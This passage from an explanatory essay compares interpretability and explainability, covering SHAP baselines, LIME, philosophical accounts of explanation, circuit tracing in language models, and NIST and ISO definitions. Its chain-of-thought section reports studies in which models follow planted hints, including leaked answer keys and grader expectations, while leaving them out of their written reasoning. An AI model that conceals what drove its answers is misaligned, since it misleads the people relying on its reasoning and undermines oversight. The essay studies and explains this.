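missed payments: ½ × (0.30 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.40

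high debt: ½ × (0.20 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.30

This is the even split from earlier, and together with the baseline risk of 0.10 it adds up to 0.80.

Now suppose the baseline is an applicant with missed payments only. Adding the refused applicant's missed payments changes nothing, because the baseline already has them. Adding her high debt always raises the risk from 0.30 to 0.80:

missed payments: ½ × (0.30 − 0.30) + ½ × (0.80 − 0.80) = 0

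high debt: ½ × (0.80 − 0.30) + ½ × (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.50

The model, the applicant and the method are unchanged, but missed payments, which had the larger share before, now have none.

Lundberg and Lee's own definition of SHAP starts from the model's average prediction instead of its prediction for one person. If the program fills in missing features with values from other people in the data, the result is the same as using each of those people as the baseline in turn and averaging the results. The lender must therefore choose which people to include. The averages in the last two rows of the table are calculated as if the kinds of applicant included in each were equally common.

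| Baseline | Baseline risk | Missed payments | High debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Missed payments only | 0.30 | 0 | 0.50 |
| High debt only | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Average of all four kinds of applicant | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Average of the three kinds the lender approves | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

Each row adds up to 0.80 and satisfies the three conditions. Lundberg and Lee prove that only one answer exists for a given way of representing missing features. The baseline is part of that representation, so the rows don't contradict the proof.

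Someone who knows lending has to make that choice. A borrower may be able to pay off a debt within months, but a missed payment stays on her record much longer. If she wants to know what she can do about her refusal, the second row is the most useful, because 0.50 is exactly how much her risk would fall if she cleared the debt. The model has no information about which of her problems she can fix. Lundberg and Lee say that the user of DeepLIFT, an attribution method for neural networks, chooses the reference value, which should be typical and uninformative. For a patient's temperature, that might be 37 °C, but choosing it over 0 °C requires knowledge of the human body.

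Lundberg and Lee also allow a choice about how to treat correlated features. They define v(S) as the expected output given what is known about the applicant, but they allow a simpler calculation that treats the features as independent. To see the difference, suppose half the lender's applicants live in the north and half in the south, and none has high debt. In the north, 60% of applicants have missed payments, compared with 20% in the south. The black box never uses addresses.

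A northern applicant with missed payments has a risk of 0.30, while the expected risk is 0.22 for someone in the north and 0.18 for applicants overall. Under the full definition, her address gets ½ × (0.22 − 0.18) + ½ × (0.30 − 0.30) = 0.02, and her missed payments get the other 0.10. Under the simpler calculation, her address gets zero, because changing it never changes the output. The simpler calculation is right if she wants to know what the model uses, while the full definition also reflects what can be inferred about her from her address.

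### Features that people can read

LIME depends on knowledge of the field because someone has to choose which features it will add and remove before it makes any copies. A text classifier may represent words as long lists of numbers, so Ribeiro and colleagues let LIME remove whole words instead. For images, it removes patches of similar pixels. Such features can't explain some behaviour, and Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". The brown tint covers the whole picture, so the presence of particular patches can't account for the label.

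In the lender's case, the readable feature might be "high debt", while the model uses the exact amount. LIME would then have to substitute a specific amount when it removes "high debt". Zero, the average and an amount just under the limit would all count as "not high", but the model could give each a different risk. LIME could also create applicants who can't exist, such as someone with no debt who missed a debt payment last week. The explanation would then depend partly on how the model treats such applicants.

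Cope and McBurney (2021), in *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness*, see this as a general problem with interpretability techniques. All of them need a fixed "interpretable domain" (a representation space, in the terms used earlier) in which to express their results. They point out that no formal procedure can establish whether a domain is interpretable, and that a domain that suits some people may not suit others. Ribeiro and colleagues partly agree, saying that machine-learning practitioners may be able to read a small network of probabilities, while lay people may prefer a short list of weighted features.

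The reader also needs knowledge of the field. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which patients' ID numbers correlated strongly with the diagnosis. A model trained on it could appear accurate and then fail on new patients. An attribution that listed the ID number would expose the fault, but only to a reader who knew that ID numbers have no medical meaning.

### The question behind the numbers

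According to Miller, a why-question contrasts what happened with something that did not happen. A baseline supplies that alternative. If the refused applicant compares herself with her neighbour, who has only high debt, the third row of the table applies, with 0.60 for missed payments and 0 for high debt. If she compares herself with a friend who has missed payments and no debt, the second row applies.

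The baseline therefore determines which question is answered, and a program that uses the same baseline for everyone always answers the same one. A chart showing 0.40 and 0.30 would correctly explain why an applicant's risk is higher than that of someone with neither problem. But an applicant who had asked for a comparison with her neighbour could easily mistake the chart for that comparison and conclude that her debt had counted against her in it.

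In *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, Räz (2024) argues that not all explanations are contrastive, and that contrastive explanations can also compare models or data. The applicant could ask why this lender refused her when another lender, with a different model, approved her. She could also ask whether the black box would have refused her if the lender had trained it on more recent borrowers. No baseline in the table answers either question, because each row changes only the input.

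Someone also has to choose which output to explain. The table divides up the applicant's risk, but the lender's letter is about a refusal. If a refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0, and the baseline has neither problem, each problem gets a Shapley value of ½, because neither leads to a refusal alone but both together do. The scorecard makes the same four decisions as the black box, so for any baseline the two have the same Shapley values for the decision.

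LIME and Kernel SHAP would therefore give the same explanation of a refusal by either model, although one model adds 3 and 2 and the other does something no one can follow. These methods work on every model because they ignore its internals, so they can't show how it reached its answer. In a 2025 survey of the field, Mumuni and Mumuni similarly warn that a post hoc explanation may not reflect the true reasons for a prediction.

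### Explanations that nobody has to understand

A defender of generality could reply that baselines and readable features affect only how people present an explanation, and that a complete explanation exists whatever they choose. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue for something close to this. They complain that machine-learning researchers have reinvented the concept of explanation, which philosophers of science have studied for decades. They apply four well-known philosophical accounts of explanation to an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms by the density of breast tissue. In clinical use, the network's results matched those of experts 90% of the time.

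| Account | What an explanation does | Applied to the network |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive-nomological | Deduces an event from laws and particular facts | Deduces the category from the network's weights and the numbers in the image |
| Inductive-statistical | Shows that an event was probable, given statistical laws and facts | Cites the training procedure and data that make correct answers probable |
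| Causal-mechanical | Places an event among causal processes and interactions | Traces signals through the layers |
| New mechanist | Identifies the parts and activities that regularly produce an event | Describes how nodes and layers turn an image into a category |

The main claim of Erasmus and colleagues, the indefeasibility thesis, is that making an explanation more complex does not stop it from being an explanation. Suppose a steel ball rolls across a table because someone has brought a magnet near it. A simple explanation deduces the movement from the law that magnets attract ferrous metals. A longer one might add the distance, the friction and a more detailed law of magnetic force. The longer one is harder to understand, but the movement still follows from the premises. In the same way, a deduction from millions of weights is still a deduction. They conclude that a more accurate model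 may be harder to understand but is no harder to explain, so there is no trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

This depends on separating explanation from understanding. Erasmus and colleagues hold that people can explain things they do not understand, as students often do while learning, but cannot understand things they cannot explain. Whether something is an explanation depends only on its premises and how they connect to the conclusion, while understanding it depends partly on the person.

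They then define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. In one of their examples, someone replaces the variable v with "radiologically white tissue" throughout an explanation of the mammogram network. Another way to interpret an explanation is to make it local, so that it covers fewer cases. An explanation of a network that has learned to return the absolute value of a number needs a rule for negative numbers, but someone interested only in positive numbers can use the simpler rule that the output equals the input. A third way is to approximate. Erasmus and colleagues place LIME and SHAP here because both approximate a model near a single case.

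An exact equivalent doesn't guarantee success either. A decision tree can imitate a network as closely as anyone wants, but trees that imitate useful networks tend to be very large. Erasmus and colleagues compare this with someone who understands a sentence but not its exact equivalent in a foreign language. Muggleton and colleagues' experiment with family relations fits this point, since students did worse when "q1" replaced "father", even though the logic stayed the same.

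This is probably the best case for calling explainability general and interpretability specific to an audience. But it makes explanations very easy to provide. By this standard, the lender could have explained the refusal by sending the applicant every parameter of the black box, her two answers and the calculation leading to 0.80. Erasmus and colleagues accept that their thesis allows many bad or unsatisfying explanations. An applicant who asks for an explanation wants what they call an interpretation, so someone still has to choose the baseline, the features and the question.

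### Objections from philosophers

Some philosophers think something counts as an explanation only if it suits its audience. Erasmus and colleagues reply that people can choose whichever account of explanation fits their purpose without making the audience part of the definition. They add that separating explanation from understanding makes the real difficulty easier to see.

Prasetya, in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, accepts their approach and their verdict on the four accounts, but adds a fifth, Kitcher's unificationist account, on which complexity does matter. On this account, a good explanation derives many kinds of facts from a few patterns of argument, as Newton's laws do for the motion of planets, projectiles and tides. An explanation of the mammogram network would need its huge number of weights as premises, and the only conclusions anyone can draw from them are about images of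 breasts. Prasetya concludes that such networks are not explainable in this sense, and that people should ask in what sense a system is explainable instead of whether it is.

The lender's two models differ in how many premises they need, since the scorecard uses only two numbers and a limit, but not in their range of conclusions, since the scorecard covers only loans. On Kitcher's account, then, a model that everyone calls interpretable may explain very little. Erasmus and Brunet answer that networks are explainable in a way that should satisfy unificationists, and that interpretability methods offer ways to achieve unification. But if the unity comes from those methods, it belongs to what the original paper calls interpretation, not to the list of weights alone.

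In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez criticizes the conclusion that Erasmus and colleagues draw from the indefeasibility thesis, that opaque machine-learning systems are scientifically explainable. He argues that this claim is trivial if "explanation" means whatever physically or computationally produced the output, since something produces every output. He considers it false if "explainable" means that people can always give a true description of what produced the output.

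One of his reasons is that nobody can verify the weights in a network's hidden layers, because many different weights would fit the training data equally well. This seems to confuse whether the data determine the weights with whether anyone can check them. The network's owner can read the exact weights that training produced, even if the data allowed others. The objection has more force for outsiders, such as an applicant whose lender keeps its model secret.

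His objection about laws is stronger. Hempel, who developed the deductive-nomological account, required a law to be general and denied that a summary of particular facts could serve as one. Páez argues that a list of weights is such a summary, describing one artefact built for one purpose. Erasmus and colleagues could reply that a network gives an output for any image, including ones that nobody has taken yet. The weights would then be general over images, but they would still describe only one network. Similarly, "This lender gives everyone with both problems a risk of 0.80" is general over applicants, but it is closer to a company policy than to a law of nature.

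He also points out that the four accounts explain individual events, so they can't explain a model as a whole. A surrogate for the whole model would not solve this, because Erasmus and colleagues want explanations to be true and a surrogate is always partly false. Páez would replace "explainable AI" with "understandable AI" and judge people's understanding by how successfully they use a system. *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* questions the whole debate because most philosophers have applied theories of scientific explanation and left aside the mathematical nature of the models. The black box's 0.80 follows from a calculation, so explaining it may be more like explaining a theorem than explaining why a steel ball moved.

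### What the listener has to know

In *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Sokol and Flach define explainability as a process in which the listener reaches understanding by reasoning about transparent information in light of background knowledge. For example, a linear model with a reasonable number of features is transparent, but the listener can reason about it only if she knows what its weights mean, whether the features are on the same scale and how correlations between them affect the weights.

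Either the listener or a program can do the reasoning. A person can follow a small decision tree from a picture but gets lost in a large one. A program could search the large tree for a similar applicant whom the lender approved and report how the two applicants differ. A picture of a tree can also mislead people who lack the background knowledge to read it. Sokol and Flach cite a study by Bell and colleagues in which lay people who saw such a picture wrongly assumed that the feature at the top was the most important.

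They also doubt that post hoc methods are as universal as they look. Developers can apply them to any model, but they suit some models better than others, and a faithful result depends on choosing and adjusting the parts for each use. The choice of σ in the lender's case is a small example.

Sokol and Flach make explainability depend on background knowledge and Erasmus and colleagues do not, but much of this apparent contradiction is about what to call an explanation. Both accounts include something that exists regardless of the audience, which Sokol and Flach call transparent information and Erasmus and colleagues call an explanation. Both also include a step that depends on the audience. A refused applicant needs both the information and that step.

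Cope and McBurney try to measure the step that depends on the listener. They define an explanation's effectiveness as

understanding afterwards − understanding beforehand

with each amount between 0 and 1. The result can be negative, because an explanation can leave someone more confused than before, even if she believes it helped. Their measure of understanding combines several quantities, including how compactly a person stores the information, how well she can use it and whether she says she understands. Because they multiply these together, someone who says she doesn't understand scores zero however well she performs. Nobody can calculate the measure exactly either, since it relies on quantities that no computer program can compute. Still, the definition applies to any subject and any listener, and its value depends on both.

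The same is true of LIME and SHAP. The procedure is general, since a lender and a hospital can use the same formula and even the same software. But the content of the explanation is specific to each of them, because each has to decide which output to explain, what to compare it with and which features its readers will recognize. If they use the software's defaults, a programmer who may know nothing about loans or patients has made those decisions.

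Interpretability works in much the same way. Researchers can use the same procedure in every field to test how well people follow a model, but the constraints that make a model readable differ between fields. Someone who calls interpretability domain-specific and explainability general is therefore comparing the content of interpretability with the procedure of explainability.

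## What do the words mean for large language models?

Researchers who study large language models usually use "interpretability" in yet another sense, to mean mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a trained network computes internally. A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Such networks are far too big for anyone to read, so there is no choice between a scorecard and a black box.

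According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared publicly in a series of posts that OpenAI researchers began in March 2020. Interpretability then mostly meant saliency maps, feature attributions that highlight the pixels with the most influence on an image classifier. Researchers increasingly doubted these maps, and Olah wanted a name that distinguished his work on circuits, groups of connected units in a network that together produce some behaviour. Rudin also distrusts feature attributions, but she proposes replacing black-box models with readable ones, whereas Olah tried to explain them by studying their internal workings.

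### Tracing one answer through a network

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic in March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". The answer alone doesn't show whether the model went from Dallas to Texas and then to its capital, as a person would, or memorized the answer from a similar sentence in its training text.

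Looking at single neurons doesn't help much, because a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things. A likely reason is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, get around this by training a second network, the replacement model, to reproduce what the neurons contribute at each layer. In place of neurons it has "features". The lender's features are inputs, but here a feature is an internal unit that often stands for one recognizable thing, such as Texas. Training looks for the lowest value of

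Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ × sparsity penalty

Here y is the original neurons' output at a layer, ŷ is the replacement's approximation of it, and the sum runs over the layers. The penalty grows as more features become active, and λ sets its strength. Rudin and colleagues' formula for a readable model also adds a penalty to an error, but they measure the error against data rather than against another model's outputs. The replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which roughly a hundred are active at any token.

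People then label each feature by reading passages where it is active. Features that respond to a particular word, or make the model more likely to write one, are the easiest to label.

Next, a program draws a graph of how the active features affect each other on this one text. Each contribution is a feature's activity multiplied by a weight, and the contributions add up. Suppose "Texas" has an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 towards a feature for saying "Austin", while "say a capital" has an activity of 3 and a weight of 1. They contribute 2 and 3, for a total of 5. In the lender's black box, 0.40 of the risk came from the two problems together and could not obviously be assigned to either one. Ameisen and colleagues avoid such remainders by holding fixed the parts of the network where inputs interact, chiefly attention, which moves information between tokens. As a result, the graph shows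 what information moved but not why.

Even a short text can produce millions of connections, so the program removes the least important ones. What remains typically has a tenth of the nodes and explains four-fifths as much of the behaviour. Researchers group related features by hand. For the Dallas sentence, this left a path from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin, as well as a shortcut to the answer.

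The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude itself. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing activity inside Claude. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active and the model named other state capitals. They also ran the sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features for California. When they ran the original sentence with these features in place of the Texas ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the answer depended on an internal step that identified the state, since a memorized "Austin" would not have changed to the capital of California.

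However, the method often fails. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the texts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. In a test on a smaller network, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's only half the time. For any single text, Ameisen and colleagues add corrections that make the replacement model's outputs match exactly, but it may still compute them differently, just as the lender's scorecard could match all four of the black box's decisions and still work differently.

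### Post hoc, but from the inside

By Rudin's test, circuit tracing is a post hoc explanation, because nobody constrained Claude to make it understandable and the graph comes from a second model trained afterwards to imitate it. In Lipton's narrower terms, neither network is simulatable. The replacement model has something like decomposability, since many of its features have meanings, but the original neurons are as hard to understand as before.

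Still, tracing a model's internals differs from LIME and Kernel SHAP, which can't distinguish a refusal by the scorecard from a refusal by the black box. A trace could, and researchers can test it by changing an internal step and observing the effect. Rudin's division doesn't capture this difference, because "post hoc" describes when an explanation was made and by what, but not whether it used evidence from inside the model. Researchers who call this work interpretability are referring to that evidence.

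### Two communities and four meanings

"Mechanistic" should say what kind of evidence a researcher has, but Saphra and Wiegreffe find that it often doesn't. They distinguish four uses.

| Sense | What counts as mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Finding causal steps inside a network that lead from input to output |
| Broad technical | Any description of a network's internals |
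| Narrow cultural | Any work from the community that formed around the phrase |
| Broad cultural | Any interpretability research in AI, especially on language models |

The Dallas study is mechanistic in all four senses. A study that only correlates neurons with parts of speech meets the broad technical sense but not the narrow one, because it doesn't show that the neurons cause anything. LIME applied to a language model is mechanistic only in the broad cultural sense. Some researchers want a stricter technical definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output, which would exclude most early work.

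The cultural senses come from a split between two groups. Researchers in natural language processing were analysing the internals of language networks by 2016, and they held their first dedicated workshop in 2018. The mechanistic community began in computer vision, where its methods were new, and turned to language models around 2021. Many of its members joined from outside the field because they feared that these models could threaten humanity's existence. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers, where many of the older group never saw it. When the newcomers began to publish at conferences, the older group complained that they were reinventing known methods.

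By then it was hard to say what made a method mechanistic. Neel Nanda's 2022 guide to the field included activation patching, which tests parts of a network by altering their activity, but excluded the paper he credited with the technique. Some mechanistic researchers have returned to gradient-based feature attribution, the family of methods from which Olah had wanted to distinguish his work. Meanwhile, many of the older researchers adopted the label, partly because students and funders were looking for it. The word "mechanistic" in a paper's title may therefore reflect the researchers' community more than their method. Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the field whose history they tell, and their account of the quarrel relies partly on social-media posts, but the inconsistent classifications are easy to check.

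### When a model writes out its reasoning

Language models can also produce an explanation without anyone examining their internals. Many write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer, and developers train reasoning models to do this at length. A chain of thought looks much like the chain of rules that an expert system could display, but the model may not have reached its answer that way.

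In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' reasoning acknowledges what influenced their answers by planting hints in multiple-choice questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes their study and repeats its design with more models. A model answers each question first without a hint and then with one. If it switches to the hinted answer, the researchers count the hint as an influence and check whether the reasoning acknowledges it. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

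Young put 498 questions to 12 models whose parameters are publicly available, using six kinds of hint that all pointed to a wrong answer. In one, the model was told that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, and in another, that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Three others placed the answer in the question's metadata, described it as what the automated grader expected, or presented it as the result of unauthorized access to the answer key. The sixth, which moved the answer to first place, rarely changed what the models chose. The other five changed the models' choices in 10,276 cases.

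| Hint | Cases | Acknowledged, according to one language-model judge | Acknowledged, according to keywords and a panel of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own earlier choice | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Automated grader | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

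The models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% by the single judge's count, and size explained little of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its figure in the Anthropic study. Young suggests that its score was higher because his hints were more explicit, his judge was more generous and the model may have changed.

The rate in the professor's row depends heavily on what counts as an admission. The keyword search accepts any reasoning that mentions the expert's view, while the single judge checks whether the reasoning depends on it. If a model writes that a professor favours C and then argues for C on other grounds, the search counts that as a full acknowledgement. So the higher rates in Young's study don't show that written reasoning has become more faithful since 2025.

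Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for words connected with the hints. He found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning passages but only 28.6% of the answers, and concludes that models systematically suppress acknowledgement of the hints. This conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because the instructions asked only for one option and an answer can leave out a hint because it is brief. The gap still matters to anyone who sees only the answer.

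Planted hints are artificial, and a model might disclose ordinary influences more often. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. For example, it might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked whether it is shorter. Reasoning models were more faithful than others in this study, but not entirely faithful.

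### Readable but unfaithful

Suppose the lender gives its files to a language model, and a branch manager has added the note "I would decline this one" to one file. The model declines the application, and its written reasoning covers missed payments and high debt but not the note. The applicant can read all of that reasoning, but if the note decided the matter, she could pay off her debt, apply again and be refused again.

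Under most of the earlier definitions, this text would not be an explanation. Miller would call it a justification. Erasmus and colleagues require an explanation's premises to be true. Gilpin and colleagues would not even call the text interpretable, since an interpretable explanation has to describe the system's internals. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues come closest to accepting it, because they ask for "details or reasons" that make a model's functioning clear, and a reader who doesn't know about the note would think the functioning was clear. Under Saeed and Omlin's definition, the text would be highly interpretable, since it fits what the applicant already believes about credit.

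Written reasoning also fits neither half of Rudin's division. The model is not readable, but the text isn't post hoc in the usual sense either, because the model writes it before the answer and can use it to produce the answer. Young describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes to see whether the answer changed. The size of the effect depended on the task, so a chain of thought may be part of the calculation in one case and barely affect the answer in another, and a reader can't tell which from the text alone.

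Practitioners care about this difference. Those whom Dhaini and colleagues interviewed named faithfulness and simplicity as the main requirements for a useful explanation, and 73% reported low satisfaction with the methods they had.

### What a model is ready to say

If a model's written reasoning leaves something out, researchers can look for it in the network. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, do this with a technique they call the Jacobian lens. For a given layer, they measure how a small change in activity there would alter the network's final layer, now or later in the text, and average the result over a thousand texts. The average, J, lets them turn the activity h at that layer into a probability for every token:

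softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here norm rescales the numbers, W converts the final layer into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The tokens at the top of the list are the ones this activity tends to make the model output, on average across many contexts.

In one test, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was prominent in the lens just before the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped the internal direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". In another test, they told the model to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" at one layer and "seven" at a later one, although neither number appeared in the model's written text.

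The lens finds activity that affects what a model says, so some agreement between the lens and the model's reports is built in. In a stronger test, Gurnee and colleagues split the internal representation of a concept into the part that the lens can express, which accounted for only 6% to 7% of the representation's variance, and the remainder. They then swapped each part between two concepts, scaling both changes to the same size. Swapping the part that the lens can express put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

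Models also use information that is missing from the lens. When the model was asked to continue a passage in the past tense, it chose words in the right tense, but "past" did not appear in the lens. The word did appear when the model was asked when the events took place. This suggests that written reasoning may omit a real influence because the influence was never in a form the model could readily put into words. The experiment did not involve hints, however, so it doesn't explain the omissions that Young counted.

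The paper takes its title from a theory of consciousness, although Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) comment on the paper from a neuroscientific perspective in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*. They exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the Anthropic researchers while the team was still revising the paper, partly in response to those exchanges. Their commentary is useful expert criticism, but not an independent replication.

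The lens fits both words, although they are usually treated as separate. It examines a network's internals, which is what interpretability means in this field. But it finds the part of those internals that the model could report, which may include reasons for an output, and most of the practitioners in Dhaini and colleagues' study would associate such reasons with explainability.

### Interpretability as a conversation

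Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, extend the word "interpretability" to include dialogue with the model. They propose that a language model should help people understand it by inferring what the user knows and adjusting its explanations to fit. They call this agentic interpretability and contrast it with "inspective" methods, such as circuit tracing, which examine the model's internals.

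For example, a loan officer might tell such a model that she expects missed payments and high debt to have separate effects. A chart showing 0.40 and 0.30 would not correct that mistake. A model that teaches well would detect it, ask her to predict the risk for someone with only missed payments, and use her wrong answer to explain that the two problems compound. This proposal concerns explainability by Sokol and Flach's definition, but Kim and colleagues call it interpretability.

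The proposal depends on the model knowing something about itself, and Kim and colleagues concede that models often don't know why they behave as they do. They compare models to native speakers who form correct sentences but can't state the rules. They also accept that conversation may miss important behaviour and is a poor choice when the stakes are high and a model may be deceptive. They suggest that researchers could combine the two approaches by altering a network's internals while asking it to explain what changed, then checking its account against the evidence.

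Their examples are hypothetical, and testing the idea would be difficult because every conversation differs. One test they suggest is to ask people to predict what the model will do with new inputs, which is Doshi-Velez and Kim's forward simulation. They also suggest using language models in place of the human learners during development to save money. Ai and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because language models' ratings of explanations poorly predicted whether the explanations helped people.

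### Who can label a feature

Even inside the network, interpretability is still linked to a domain, mainly because a person has to name the features found there. A feature is a pattern of numbers until someone gives it a label such as "Texas", and this labeling is interpretation in exactly Montavon and colleagues' sense. The representation space also limits which labels are possible. The basic Jacobian lens can return only single tokens from the model's vocabulary, and many important concepts need several.

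The audience's knowledge matters even more. Lindsey and colleagues described a patient to Claude 3.5 Haiku who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, a headache and pain under the right ribs, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. Its internal features included several for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, which the researchers had not mentioned. When they suppressed those features, the model instead suggested decreased appetite, which is common in gallbladder disease.

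Anyone can follow the arrows in that graph, but judging whether they describe good diagnosis requires medical knowledge. In a similar case, the model proposed asking a man with swollen ankles about chest pain. That question would help a doctor distinguish heart failure from a blocked artery, but Lindsey and colleagues could not tell from the graph whether the model had compared the two conditions. They add that some of the shortcuts they saw looked more clinically sound than others.

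The field of application affects the labels but not the method. Ameisen and colleagues used the same procedure to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path computes the last digit while others estimate the size of the total, and together they give 95. The researchers could plot each feature's activity for every pair of one- or two-digit numbers, and this plot completely described the feature for that task. A feature about preeclampsia can't be plotted this way because nobody can list all the texts in which it might be active.

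Some features may have no name in any field. Kim and colleagues expect language models to develop concepts that people lack, as the chess program AlphaZero did. They describe work that adds a new word to a model's vocabulary for one of the model's own concepts, such as its concept of a good answer. People would have to learn what the word means before they could use it as a label, just as loan officers had to learn what points mean.

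The reader of a model can also be a language model. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) starts from properties that help people read a model, including sparsity, additivity and monotonicity, and adapts them for language models. Its tests of interpretability also use language models, and it leaves open how well the tests measure what a person would understand. In Muggleton and colleagues' notation, C(S, P) still depends on a population S, but S now consists of machines.

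## Which words do laws and standards use, and what do they require?

A lender can ignore researchers' disagreements about interpretability and explainability, but it must obey laws that use related words. Official standards also define the two terms. If the law attached a different duty to each term, the lender would need to know which duty it owed and to whom.

### NIST separates mechanism from meaning

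The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a report, *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), which argues that explainability and interpretability are distinct requirements. An explanation describes the mechanism that led to an output, often so that someone can improve the system. An interpretation relates the output to the system's purpose and to the user's goals and values. For example, when a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation may be that the car's program detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

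Broniatowski bases this on fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people store what they see or read in several forms at once, from a verbatim form with the details to a gist with only the basic meaning. People prefer to decide using the least precise form that still makes a distinction they care about. Someone who hears that the chance of rain is 6.1342% may remember only that it almost certainly won't rain, which is enough to decide whether to go to the beach.

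Getting the gist can take expertise. One of Broniatowski's examples compares classifiers that sort cases into two equally common classes. A classifier that is right 26.7% of the time looks worse than one that is right 52.4% of the time. But a computer scientist would see that reversing the first one's answers makes it right 73.3% of the time, while the second is barely better than random guessing.

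He also imagines an algorithm that recommends rejecting an applicant for a rental home. The interpretation is that she has no rental history, so she can improve her chances by building one. The explanation is that a logistic regression with certain coefficients gave her a probability of success below the cutoff. An expert could work out from the coefficients that rental history counted most, but the explanation might not include this.

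Most of the practitioners Dhaini and colleagues interviewed used the words the other way round, with interpretability referring to a model's internals. In that sense the lender's black box is not interpretable, but by Broniatowski's definition its output can be. A loan officer who knows that 0.80 is a risk of default, and that the lender accepts 0.30 but not 0.80, can make sense of the output and act on it even though she can't follow the calculation. By the same definition, the scorecard's sum, 3 + 2 = 5, is an explanation, and it becomes an interpretation only for someone who knows what the points stand for and where the limit is.

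The psychology gives good reason to think that people use both detailed and simple versions of the same information, and Broniatowski adds that people differ in which they prefer. But the psychology doesn't show that "explanation" is the right name for the detailed version and "interpretation" for the simple one.

His rental example also makes the distinction between explanation and interpretation less clear. He counts a landlord as giving a causal explanation when the landlord tells an applicant that she was unsuccessful because she has no rental history, and that people without one are a higher risk. But she would learn nothing more from the interpretation.

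### The definitions in NIST's framework

NIST kept the distinction in later documents. Its draft taxonomy of AI risk (NIST, 2021) calls a system explainable if people can easily understand its operations, and interpretable if they can use its output to make a meaningful decision. *AI RMF 1.0*, NIST's January 2023 framework for managing AI risks, defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and interpretability as the meaning of a system's output in the context of its designed purpose.

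In the NIST framework's summary, transparency can answer what happened in the system, explainability how the system made a decision, and interpretability why it made that decision and what it means to the user. Among researchers, Miller also ties interpretability to "why".

NIST's framework departs from Broniatowski on the role of the audience. He describes an explanation as independent of context and usually best suited to technical staff, whereas NIST recommends describing how a system functions in a way that suits each user's role, knowledge and skill. A lender following that advice would explain the black box differently to a developer and to a loan officer, so audience knowledge matters for both explainability and interpretability.

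No lender has to adopt these definitions. The web page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* describes the framework as voluntary and under revision. One reason for the revision, according to the online edition of *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), is that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation; diversity, equity and inclusion; and climate change. Those subjects are unrelated to the two definitions, though NIST could still change the definitions.

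### One umbrella term at ISO/IEC

ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, instead use "explainability" as an umbrella term in technical specification TS 6254, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025). The specification acknowledges that terminology in the field is inconsistent, and it uses the umbrella term to help organizations meet legal requirements "labelled one way or another".

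It defines explainability as a property of an AI system that lets a given human audience comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour. According to a note, explainability methods can enable interpretations as well as produce explanations, so the definition covers both of the things that NIST separates. Like the definition by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, it refers to an audience, so the lender can't claim to meet it without saying who that audience is.

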